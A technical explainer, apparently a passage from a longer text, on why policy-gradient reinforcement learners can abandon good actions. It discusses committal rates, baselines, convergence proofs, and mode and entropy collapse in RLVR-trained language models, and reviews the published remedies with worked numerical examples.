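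Two well-known variants of the algorithm lack this protection. Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each preference affects the policy. In a softmax bandit, an agent using it that takes action a adds α r/π(a) to H(a) and leaves the other preferences unchanged. Normalized policy gradient divides the gradient by its length, so every step has the same size. The plain update shrinks as the agent becomes more certain because of the factor 1 − π(a), and both variants remove that factor.

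With exact gradients this is an advantage, because the loss shrinks exponentially under both variants, compared with 1/t for the plain method. With sampled actions, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that either variant has a positive probability of settling on any action, good or bad. In the example, each choice of A under natural policy gradient raises A's preference by at least 0.8α, so during an unbroken run of A, B's probability falls exponentially and its sum over all steps is finite. With α = 1 and equal initial preferences, about 36% of agents take A at every step. The rewards in this example are fixed and neither action is ever penalized. An earlier penalty for B would only have raised A's starting probability.

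To measure this tendency, Mei, Dai and colleagues define the committal rate of an algorithm on an action. Suppose the agent takes that action at every step. The committal rate is then the least upper bound of the exponents c for which the combined probability of all other actions shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^c. The plain method has a committal rate of 1, and the two variants have an infinite one. To find the best action with probability 1, an agent must have a rate of at most 1 on every inferior action. This condition isn't sufficient, since an agent that never changes its policy also meets it, with a rate of 0.

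The paper also proves a trade-off between speed and certainty for algorithms that commit equally fast to the best action and to at least one inferior one, and that meet a further technical condition. Such an algorithm can't both find the best action with probability 1 and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. Running several agents and keeping the best one is a way around this trade-off. If each agent has a 36% chance of getting stuck on A, all five agents in a group get stuck only 0.6% of the time.

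Mei, Dai and colleagues see this as one reason proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that they regard as based on natural policy gradient, gives different results with different random seeds. Their proofs don't cover PPO's limits on its updates, which they leave as an open question. The proofs also assume positive rewards without noise, and the researchers call the lack of noise a significant limitation.

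### Baselines

A baseline is a number, such as the average reward r̄, that the agent subtracts from each reward before updating, usually to reduce the variance of the updates. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) isolates another effect by comparing two baselines, 0.5 above and 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline, that give updates with the same variance. More rewards count as successes with the lower baseline, so the agent tends to repeat what it has just done, whereas with the higher baseline it tends to try something else.

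In the example with rewards of 0.8 for A and 1 for B, a baseline of 0.9 makes the agent less likely to repeat A after choosing it and more likely to repeat B. Mei, Dai and colleagues show that natural policy gradient finds the best action with probability 1, and exponentially fast, if its baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing those rewards in advance. If the baseline is above 1, each action becomes less likely whenever the agent chooses it, so the policy never settles on one action.

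Minimizing variance doesn't prevent the failure. *Beyond variance reduction* proves that natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline can still converge to an inferior policy. According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), subtracting the policy's expected reward can ensure that the agent reaches the best policy. During a long run of A, this baseline approaches 0.8, so further choices of A have little effect. Mei, Zhong and colleagues consider this baseline unrealistic because the agent would have to know its expected reward.

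The plain policy-gradient method doesn't need a baseline to converge, and using one can slow the recovery of a rare action. Mei, Zhong and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions in which the best action started with a probability of 2% or 3%. Its probability eventually approached 1, but agents that subtracted their average reward took longer. The researchers attribute the delay to these agents mostly taking one inferior action, which kept the baseline close to that action's reward, so the best action's reward was only slightly above the baseline. This can't be the full explanation, because a baseline doesn't change the expected update. Without a baseline, trying the best action raises its preference by more, but each choice of the inferior action also lowers it by more.

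### Why the plain method always recovers in a bandit

Until recently, guarantees for the plain method required a step size that was very small or shrank over time. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that with any constant step size, however large, the agent's chance of choosing the best action approaches 1 with probability 1.

The first part of the proof shows that the agent can't end up taking only one action. It relies on the general fact that, with probability 1, an agent takes an action infinitely often if the action's probabilities over all steps add up to infinity, and only finitely often if their sum is finite.

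Suppose that from some point on the agent takes only action i. Then the probability of each other action, summed over all steps, is finite. The agent takes each of these actions only finitely many times, and each time the action's preference changes by a limited amount. On all other steps, the preference changes by at most a constant times the action's probability, so those changes also have a finite sum. The preferences of all the other actions therefore stay bounded.

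When the agent takes action i, the preference H(i) changes in proportion to 1 − π(i), the combined probability of the other actions. These changes therefore also have a finite sum, and H(i) stays bounded. Every preference is then bounded, so every action's probability stays above some positive number. Each action's probabilities then sum to infinity over time, so the agent takes every action infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. Natural policy gradient lacks the factor 1 − π(i), so H(i) can grow without limit and the argument fails.

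The agent therefore keeps trying at least two actions. If there are only two, the expected update to the better one's preference is always positive, and over time the accumulated updates outweigh the noise. With more actions, the proof also has to rule out an agent that keeps switching among inferior ones. If the agent took the best action only finitely often, that action's preference would stay bounded. The policy's average reward would eventually exceed that of the worst action the agent kept taking, so the expected update to that worst action's preference would be negative and the preference could not grow without limit. The ratio of the worst action's probability to the best action's would then stay bounded. This contradicts the paper's result that the ratio must grow without limit if the agent takes the first action infinitely often and the second only finitely often.

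The theorem assumes a bandit with bounded rewards, a separate preference for each action and no two actions with the same mean reward, though the paper conjectures that it also holds with ties. It holds for any starting preferences, so it also covers an agent whose preferences still reflect an outdated penalty, once the rewards have stopped changing. Most importantly, it describes only what happens in the limit of infinite time.

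In the paper's simulations, ten agents at each of four step sizes spent a million steps choosing among four actions with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. At step sizes of 1 and 10, every agent quickly found the best action. At a step size of 100, one of the ten was still far from it at the end, and at 1,000, three were. The earlier theory would have required a step size below 0.00007 for this problem. According to the paper, it is unclear why larger step sizes lead to longer plateaus.

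The running example suggests one mechanism. With α = 1, once B is rare, each further penalty makes the wait for the next try about e² ≈ 7.4 times longer. As with the greedy agent, there is a two-thirds chance that B's penalties will at some point outnumber its successes by one more than they do now. Since 7.4 × 2/3 is greater than 1, the waits grow faster than their probability falls, so the expected time to recovery is infinite even though recovery is certain. It is finite only if e^(2α) is below 3/2, which requires a step size below about 0.2.

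Small step sizes also make recovery slow. Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove convergence at a rate of 1/t for a step size that is about 0.00035 in the running example. With that step size, an agent that starts out choosing B 1% of the time would need about 765,000 steps to reach 50%.

### Several states and shared features

In a bandit, the expected push on the best action is always positive. With several states, it can be negative, because the advantage measures what an action is worth if the agent then follows its current policy. In the earlier example of clumsiness, action a gives no reward itself and leads to a state where one move gives +10 and another −10. If the alternative to a is worth 0, a has a positive advantage only when the agent picks the good move more than half the time. Until then, even exact updates make the agent take a less often, which gives it less practice at the good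 move. Once the agent has mastered that move, a recovers in a time inversely proportional to its remaining probability. In a chain of such states, each delay could make the next one longer.

Delays in problems with many states can be enormous. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show that the number of updates can be as large as

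(1/α) |S|^(2^(c/(1−γ)))

where |S| is the number of states, γ the discount factor and c an unspecified constant. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. This is a worst case, but it doesn't depend on sampling noise or a bad start. The result holds with exact gradients, a favorable initial policy and starting states that make exploration easy.

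Most large agents also don't have a separate preference for each action. They compute preferences from shared weights, so an update after one action changes the others. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, study the simplest case, in which each action has a list of features and its preference is a weighted sum of them. Their first two examples have four actions with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and two features:

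| Reward | Features, example 1 | Features, example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 8 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 7 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 6 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The two examples differ only in that the second and third actions have swapped features. In example 1, the agent reaches the best action from any start, given a suitable step size. In example 2, it can get stuck forever on the action worth 8, even with exact gradients, because the two best actions depend on the same weight in opposite directions. Raising the preference for the action worth 8 by 1 lowers the preference for the best action by 2. The best action soon becomes much rarer than the two worst, so the alternatives to the action worth 8 look poor on average, and the gradient pushes the weight further in the same direction.

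Researchers often judge features by the error left when a weighted sum of them is fitted to the rewards, but Lin and colleagues show that this error doesn't determine whether the agent succeeds. The error is about 14 in one pair of examples and zero in another, yet in each pair the agent always succeeds in one example and can fail in the other. They prove convergence under two other conditions. Some weighted sum of the features must rank the actions in the same order as their rewards, and the features must meet a geometric condition, which is roughly that an update favoring a better action over a worse one must not push the best action down relative to an inferior one. The guarantee for any constant step size also holds with features under similar conditions. Giving each action its own separate preference satisfies these conditions automatically.

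### Is the advantage to blame?

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argue that the usual update itself discourages exploration. In PPO and similar methods, a critic estimates v(s), the expected reward from state s under the current policy, and the agent updates in proportion to

advantage = r + γ v(s′) − v(s)

One example is a language model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The estimate v starts at 0 and is set to the latest reward after each try. The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1, which raises its probability from 50% to 73%. The next "party" has an advantage of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which lowers the preference for "party" and raises the probability of "wedding" to 82%. Another "party" has an advantage of 0 but leaves v at 0.5, so the next "wedding" is again better than expected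 and its probability rises to 88%. This can continue forever, so a small difference in reward can produce an unlimited difference in preference. The policy ends up with almost all its probability on one action, which is known as mode collapse.

Turner and Einhorn add that the method penalizes any action that isn't known to beat v. Suppose "party at Chuck-E-Cheese" would earn a reward of 2. If the model rarely follows "party" with "at Chuck-E-Cheese", the method penalizes "party", which makes the best completion harder to find.

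They propose replacing v(s) with q(s, a), an estimate for the action the agent actually took:

action-conditioned TD error = r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a)

Once q predicts an action's reward correctly, taking that action causes no further updates. In the example, "wedding" ends up with a preference of 1 and "party" with 0.5, which gives "wedding" a probability of about 62%. If pizza gives a reward of 10 and cookies give 11, the agent settles on 27% pizza and 73% cookies, whereas PPO would eventually choose cookies almost every time.

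In the running example with both step sizes equal to 1, a first penalty would lower B's probability to 27% and a second in a row would change nothing, because q would already be −1. The next success would raise it to 73%. The propensity for B can't fall far because it now depends on an estimate of B's value. When a commenter asked whether the method amounts to predicting rewards and applying softmax to the predictions, Turner agreed that it does in the tabular case with a uniform starting policy. However, the agent never settles on the better action. Even with perfect estimates of 0 and 0.2, it would take B only 55% of the time.

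Einhorn tested the method on a small transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Alternating between cooperation and defection earned the most, and PPO learned to do this almost immediately. The new method avoided collapse, but its results varied between trials and with details of the implementation. The agent tended to alternate at first and then drift, perhaps toward choosing both moves equally often, which the authors said would be disappointing.

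Commenters on the post blamed insufficient exploration. They argued that the definition of the advantage is correct and that v oscillates in the example only because its step size is fixed. They pointed to the GLIE conditions described earlier, under which an agent keeps trying every action while becoming greedy. One added that an agent that knows which action is best should take it nearly always, because it would keep incurring regret if it chose between ice cream and a slap in the face by softmax forever. Turner answered that his method converges even with a fixed step size, so the oscillation did cause the collapse in his example.

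The formula for the expected push supports the commenters' view of the oscillation. If v were always exactly the policy's average reward, "wedding" would still have a positive advantage, and its probability would still approach 1. Turner and Einhorn's point about penalized exploration holds in some cases where the reward depends on later choices. In those cases the average update can work against the best action, which never happens in a bandit. For example, "party" is worth more than "wedding" only if the model continues it with "at Chuck-E-Cheese" more than a third of the time. Below that rate, accurate advantages lower the probability of "party".

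Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, also reject the view that poor exploration is the main cause. They blame the objective of maximizing expected reward. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a, they derive

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the expected push described earlier raises the probability of the more frequent one faster, so a small lead can grow until that outcome occurs almost every time.

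The paper claims more than this equation supports. Its abstract says that the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in rewards, which is true of natural policy gradient with exact gradients but not of this equation. It also says that the initial values of pᵢaᵢ determine which outcome comes to dominate. But when one outcome is strictly best, the convergence theorems show that the policy converges to it from any starting point, because any inferior outcome that dominates eventually has a negative advantage. The paper's argument works best for outcomes with equal rewards, a case that the theorem in *Small steps no more* excludes.

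The paper's remedy, inverse-probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. The expected push on outcome i becomes proportional to rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ, which doesn't vanish when pᵢ is small. If A gives 0.8 and B gives 1, the expected push on B at a probability of 1% is about 500 times as large as under the plain method. The policy settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards, in this example 44% for A and 56% for B, so this method gives up some reward, as Turner and Einhorn's does.

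In one experiment, two goals on a grid had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. An agent trained with GRPO, a method that compares the rewards within a group of samples, found both goals early and then almost stopped visiting the second. An agent trained with the scaling kept visiting both. On three sets of puzzles with many valid answers, the scaling raised the share of valid answers that a language model found from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%.

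These results support Turner and Einhorn's broader claim that collapse can come from what the agent optimizes, even after it has discovered the alternatives. They don't support oscillation of v as the cause, and they concern outcomes that were equally good all along. For an action that has been penalized by mistake, the scaling could even be harmful. The theory assumes that rewards are never negative, and dividing by the probability would turn a penalty of −1 into −100 for an action with a probability of 1%. The practical version limits this by setting a minimum probability, but an outcome still has to appear in the sample before the agent can give it extra weight. Sinha and colleagues also note that their correction doesn't directly apply to methods with a learned critic, such as the PPO agents that Turner and Einhorn wanted to change.

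## How does falling entropy slow the correction?

How long a softmax agent waits before it tries a penalized action again depends on its policy entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Entropy is zero when one action is certain. With two actions it is highest, at 0.69, when each has a probability of 50%. An agent that takes an action with probability p at every step waits 1/p steps for it on average, so with two actions the entropy determines the wait for the rarer one:

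| Entropy | Probability of the rarer action | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 2 steps |
| 0.1 | 2% | 49 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.13% | 760 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.01% | 10,000 steps |

With three or more actions, entropy no longer determines how long the agent takes to try B again. A policy that splits its choices almost evenly between two other actions and takes B once in a million steps still has an entropy of 0.69.

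### Waiting times in the running example

Suppose a softmax agent's first try of B gave −1, so its estimates are 0 for A and −1 for B. At temperature τ it takes B with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)), so the average wait for the next try is

1 + e^(1/τ)

The wait is about 4 steps at a temperature of 1, 22,000 at 0.1 and 490 million at 0.05. The size of the gap matters just as much. If the estimate for B were −0.2 instead of −1, the wait at a temperature of 0.1 would be only 8 steps.

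One further try may not be enough. Let m be the average number of tries that B's reward sum needs to rise by one point. The next try achieves this with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 the sum falls instead and then has to rise by two points, which takes 2m tries on average. So

m = 1 + 0.4 × 2m

and m = 5. An ε-greedy agent with a constant exploration rate of 0.1 takes the lower-rated action on 5% of its steps, or once every 20. It therefore needs about 5 × 20 = 100 steps to bring an abandoned B back to a tie.

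If the exploration rate is 1/t, the agent takes B at step t with probability 1/(2t). Between step T, when it abandoned B, and a later step t, these probabilities add up to about ½ ln(t/T). The sum reaches 5 when ln(t/T) = 10, so t is e^10, or about 22,000, times T. This is the 22,000-fold growth mentioned earlier. (The same number appears at a temperature of 0.1 only by coincidence.)

The waits also vary widely. If an agent abandons B at step T, the probability that it hasn't tried B again by step t is about √(T/t). Of the agents that abandon B at step 100, half try it again by step 400, but 10% still haven't by step 10,000, and the average wait is infinite. Constant exploration avoids these delays, but the agent still takes A on 5% of its steps after it has come to prefer B, which lowers its average reward by 0.01 per step for as long as it runs.

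### Entropy bonuses and temperature schedules

An entropy bonus adds τH to the expected reward that the agent maximizes. The policy that maximizes this sum is a softmax over the action values with temperature τ, so a bonus of weight τ produces the same waits as a temperature of τ.

Suppose B gives −0.2 on average for a long time before it improves to +0.2. A policy-gradient agent with an entropy bonus of weight 0.1 will settle on taking B about 12% of the time, or once every 8 steps, and will soon notice the improvement. Afterwards it takes A 12% of the time, which lowers its average reward by 0.024 per step. A weight of 0.01 makes this loss negligible, but the agent would settle on taking B once in 490 million steps and would take far longer to notice the improvement.

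The bonus pushes the preference for an action a in proportion to

π(a) [−ln π(a) − H]

as Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive. This depends only on the policy's probabilities. If B has given −1 on its only try and another action has given −1 on each of 10,000 tries, a softmax agent takes both equally often, although only B might plausibly turn out to be good. Bonuses based on the number of tries can tell the two apart.

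A temperature schedule can fail in the same way. With τ = c/ln t, an action whose estimate is lower by Δ has a probability of about t^(−Δ/c) at step t. If Δ = 1 and c = 1, the probability is 1/t, and the agent will keep trying the action forever. If c = 0.5, it is 1/t², and an agent that rates the action this low at step 100 has only about a 1% chance of ever trying it again. The schedule is safe only if c is at least as large as the biggest gap between estimates that may be wrong.

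### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and rewards the model if the answer is correct.

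GRPO, the group-based method mentioned earlier, has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If one answer out of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If seven are right, the wrong answer's advantage is about −2.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. All tokens in an answer share its advantage, so a sensible first step followed by an arithmetic slip receives the same penalty as the slip. The problem of early clumsiness therefore also occurs in an agent that stores no action values.

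Rare solutions can take a long time to appear. Zhu and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, sampling eight answers to each of 1,024 problems per step, so a given problem came up about once every seven steps. If a correct solution has a 0.1% probability per answer, it would appear in about one in 125 groups of eight answers, or about once every 900 steps. Training on other problems can raise or lower that probability in the meantime.

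Entropy usually falls fast under this kind of training. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about 7 billion parameters. The model's average entropy per token started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and then approached zero, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. Making one update per batch of answers instead of eight hardly changed the curve.

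Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, saw the same pattern in eleven models from four families. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. The researchers fitted the curve

R = −a e^H + b

where R is performance on held-out problems and a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, performance can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. The fit describes how the two quantities move together and doesn't show that the loss of entropy is what stops further progress.

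*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes a toy example with a likely but mediocre action and a rare but better one. It finds that training first favors the likely action, and that longer training can reverse this, but, as in the bandit, only after the model samples the better action.

### Where the freed probability goes

When a model lowers the probability of one token, it has to raise the probability of others. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, show that GRPO changes the logits by the gradient-bandit update described earlier, with the advantage Â in place of the reward and η as the step size. A penalty therefore raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the likeliest ones gain the most. Here is what one penalty with η|Â| = 1 does in a vocabulary of three tokens:

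| | Before | After a penalty on the likely token | After a penalty on the rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely token | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| Middle token | 15% | 20% | 9% |
| Rare token | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| Entropy | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

A penalty on the rare token also lowers the middle token's probability by about two fifths, even though the model never sampled the middle token. All of the freed probability goes to the most likely token.

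Luo and colleagues generalize this pattern. Penalizing likely tokens or rewarding unlikely ones raises entropy, while rewarding likely tokens or penalizing unlikely ones lowers it. They attribute entropy collapse to likely tokens making up most of every successful answer. But their frequency can't be the full explanation, because Luo and colleagues also prove that the effects of likely and unlikely tokens cancel on average, to first order, if the advantages are unrelated to the tokens.

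Entropy falls if likely tokens also tend to have higher advantages. Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(ln π, change in logit)

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) checked the formula on 44 intervals between saved versions of their models, and it gave the correct direction in 42. Learning alone will therefore lower the entropy of a model whose most probable tokens are usually right.

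### Are penalties to blame?

If penalties caused most of the collapse, a model trained only on its wrong answers should suffer the most. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problem set in several ways and measured pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
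| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |

Training on wrong answers alone kept entropy close to its original level and gained nearly as much accuracy as the full methods. Training on right answers alone made entropy drop quickly, and the model became unable to solve some problems it could previously solve within 256 attempts. The difference arises because rewarding one right answer lowers the logits of all alternatives, including other right answers that the model did not write. An action can therefore become rare without being penalized.

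Negative-only training lost its advantage as performance declined after hundreds of updates. Zhu and colleagues avoided the decline by also rewarding right answers, at a tenth of the weight. This method scored 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256. They tested only Qwen models and caution that other models may respond differently.

Most tokens in a wrong answer are likely ones, and penalizing them spreads their probability to other tokens. The rare tokens in a wrong answer are more vulnerable to being suppressed. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Under GRPO, the models came to use these words mainly where they were already the likely next word. The paper attributes this to excessive penalties in wrong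 answers.

An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.002 raised the probability of irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" and lowered average scores on five mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-32B scored 23.3% with the bonus and 48.6% with plain GRPO. Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with the bonus and 57.4% without it.

Their own remedy, Lp-Reg, adds a penalty for moving away from a filtered copy of the model's distribution. The filter removes every token with less than 2% of the top token's probability and rescales the rest. If the top token has 90% probability, the cutoff is 1.8%, so the filter keeps "wait" at 3% and removes "cost" at 0.5%. The penalty applies only to tokens that pass the filter, are among the least likely 0.5% or 1% in the batch, and appear in a wrong answer. With one update per batch, the average scores rose to 52.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 60.2% for the smaller one.

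These scores support the method more than the explanation. If the filtered copy comes from the current policy, the formula as printed raises the logit of a surviving token by only π(1 − Z)/Z, where π is the token's probability and Z is the combined probability of all tokens that pass the filter. For "wait" at 3% and Z = 0.99, that is 0.0003, about a thousandth the size of the change from an advantage of −0.38. The pull toward the copy becomes substantial only when the model makes several updates on the same batch, yet that version of Lp-Reg scored lower. Huang and colleagues showed that the filter matters, since training collapsed without it. But accuracy and word counts don't measure how often a model would have succeeded if it had written "wait" at a particular point.

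### Were the lost answers any good?

Entropy collapse shows that a model samples alternatives less often, but those alternatives may have been mistakes. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, in one of two equally likely ways, and otherwise makes one of four equally likely mistakes. Its entropy over complete answers is 1.73 nats. This falls by 60% if the model stops making mistakes and still uses both correct solutions equally often, but by only 20% if it drops one correct solution in favor of the other and makes as many mistakes as before.

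Yu and colleagues formalize this by splitting entropy into parts. With p as the probability of success,

H(answers) = H(success or failure) + p H(answers, given success) + (1 − p) H(answers, given failure)

They then trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using six RLVR methods. Entropy was a poor guide to accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the larger model scored 71.0% on MATH500, up from 36.0% before training. In all twelve trained models, wrong answers had higher entropy per token than right ones.

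The researchers also grouped correct answers by solution strategy and compared the effective number of strategies before and after training. Every trained model for which they could report a figure lost some variety, but usually not much, keeping between 84% and 99.9% of the original. Models that kept more also tended to solve more problems within 64 attempts. Yu and colleagues treat this link as exploratory because it is based on one training run per method and at most six methods per model size.

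Other measurements show larger losses. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), the number of distinct solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python tasks in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it could do so for as few as 22. Such counts depend on the number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that n attempts will rarely reveal a success whose probability is far below 1/n, so an answer missing from the sample may have become rare rather than disappeared.

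*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests most directly whether the missing solutions still had value. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. A solver can list every solution and group them by opening (the first number and operator). Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and took 320 samples on each of 150 new puzzles. Between training steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions found in the samples fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. That share was 9.7% before training, when the model rarely produced a properly formatted answer, so training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it.

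To test whether the model had forgotten how to complete the missing solutions, the researchers wrote the opening for it, as in "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275, the model produced a valid solution with a chosen opening 1.8% of the time without this help and 21.2% of the time with it. The assisted rate had been 11.3% at step 50, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even though it now rarely started them. Between steps 25 and 275, the log-probability of valid solutions fell by 4.5 per token in the opening, making each token about 90 times less likely, but by only 0.28 per token in the rest of the solution.

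These results alone don't show that the openings are undervalued. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of an opening is the probability of reaching a right answer from it. Zhou and Li examined 28 openings that had appeared at step 50 but were absent from all 320 samples at step 275. When given one of them, the later model reached some valid solution 58% of the time. It completed a solution with the given opening about 13 percentage points less often than it did for openings it still used, but the margin of error allows a difference in either direction. When only one right answer is needed, a model may lose no reward by ignoring a good opening in favor of an equally good one.

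The case is stronger for 33 puzzles that the model solved at step 50 but failed to solve in 2,048 attempts at step 275. When the researchers inserted a workable opening into one of its failed attempts, the model completed a solution with that opening 17.6% of the time. The restart itself may account for part of the gain, since restarting a failed attempt without an opening led to some valid solution 11.7% of the time. Still, the neglected openings were worth more on these puzzles than what the model did instead, so it took them too rarely. The result doesn't show that PPO's critic underestimated them or that early penalties, rather than rewards for competing openings, made them rare.

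Entropy collapse was less harmful on standard mathematics benchmarks. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30%, but pass@64 barely changed, from 75.4% to 76.0%.

### What the remedies recover

PPO and GRPO limit each update by clipping. They compare a token's new probability with its probability when the model generated it, and usually ignore further increases once the ratio exceeds 1.2 and further decreases once it drops below 0.8. A token at 90% can never reach the upper limit, but a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. If the limit were strict, a token would need at least 22 successful rounds to grow from 1% to 50%. Asymmetric clipping, or Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28, which reduces the minimum to 16 rounds.

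*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* confirmed in 2025 that removing the upper limit increases entropy and removing the lower one reduces it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with eight updates per batch, Clip-Higher raised the average score of Qwen3-14B from 51.1% to 56.2%. But in Yu and colleagues' comparison, DAPO, a method that includes Clip-Higher, kept slightly less variety among correct strategies than GRPO (88.8% against 89.6% for the larger model). Asymmetric clipping has no effect in strictly on-policy training with a single update per batch, because the ratio is always 1.

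Token reweighting changes the strength of individual updates. Luo and colleagues multiply the advantages of the least likely tokens in successful answers whenever entropy drops below a target. They report average accuracy 4 to 8 percentage points higher than DAPO's on two sets of competition problems. Xu and colleagues scale all entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and all entropy-lowering updates by 1 − λ. If a batch would lower entropy by 3 units and raise it by 1, setting λ = 0.5 changes both amounts to 1.5, so they cancel.

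Cui and colleagues target the tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that their Clip-Cov method cancels the updates for a few of these tokens, while KL-Cov penalizes changes to them. No reweighting can strengthen a token that has stopped appearing in the samples. According to *Recipe*, the methods' page in the verl training library, they improved on GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. In Yu and colleagues' larger model, KL-Cov preserved 92.3% of the variety among correct strategies, a modest gain over GRPO's 89.6%. Clip-Cov did slightly better until its accuracy on MATH500 suddenly fell from 60.8% to 0.2%.

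A KL penalty charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. With weight β, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref × e^(reward/β)

If the reference model writes two correct solutions in a ratio of 9 to 1, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps that ratio, whereas plain policy gradients can drift toward using only one. Unlike an entropy bonus, the penalty doesn't favor words that are very unlikely under the reference model. But it offers little protection to a promising opening that the model still fails to complete correctly. With β = 0.001, the weight Zhu and colleagues used for PPO and GRPO, a reward lower by just 0.01 reduces an action's relative probability by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Despite this penalty, GRPO's pass@256 on MATH ended up below that of the untrained model.

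After collapse, sampling at a higher temperature recovers little. Zhou and Li raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1 on 100 of their Countdown puzzles, with 64 samples per puzzle. The share of valid solutions found rose from 11.1% to 12.7%, while pass@1 fell from 27.8% to 26.4%. Averaging some of the model's later layers with their weights from step 50 worked better, raising the share to 15.2% without reducing accuracy. Taking half of the samples from the step-50 model raised the share to 21.1%, but pass@1 dropped to 16.1% because the earlier model was much less accurate.

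## Do neural networks hold the low estimate still?

A neural network's low estimate for an abandoned action, unlike an entry in a table, can change even if the agent never tries that action again. The network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so an update after any other action can change this estimate.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call these side effects churn. For a small update after action a, they derive

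change in Q(b) ≈ α δ(a) k(a, b)

Here δ(a) is the target for a minus its current estimate, and k(a, b) is the dot product of the gradients of the two estimates, which measures how much they depend on the same weights. Actions a and b may belong to different states. If the estimates are stored in a table, k is zero for any two different entries.

### An example with two features

Suppose an agent computes each estimate as a weighted sum of two features. Both weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.5. Action A has the features (1, 0). Action B has either (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.6, 0.8), so its overlap k with A is 0.6 or −0.6. The agent gets a reward of −1 the first time it tries B, and then chooses greedily.

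| | Q(A), overlap 0.6 | Q(B), overlap 0.6 | Q(A), overlap −0.6 | Q(B), overlap −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the penalty for B | −0.30 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| After many tries of A, which gives 0 | 0 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.32 |
| If A then starts to give +1 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | −0.92 |

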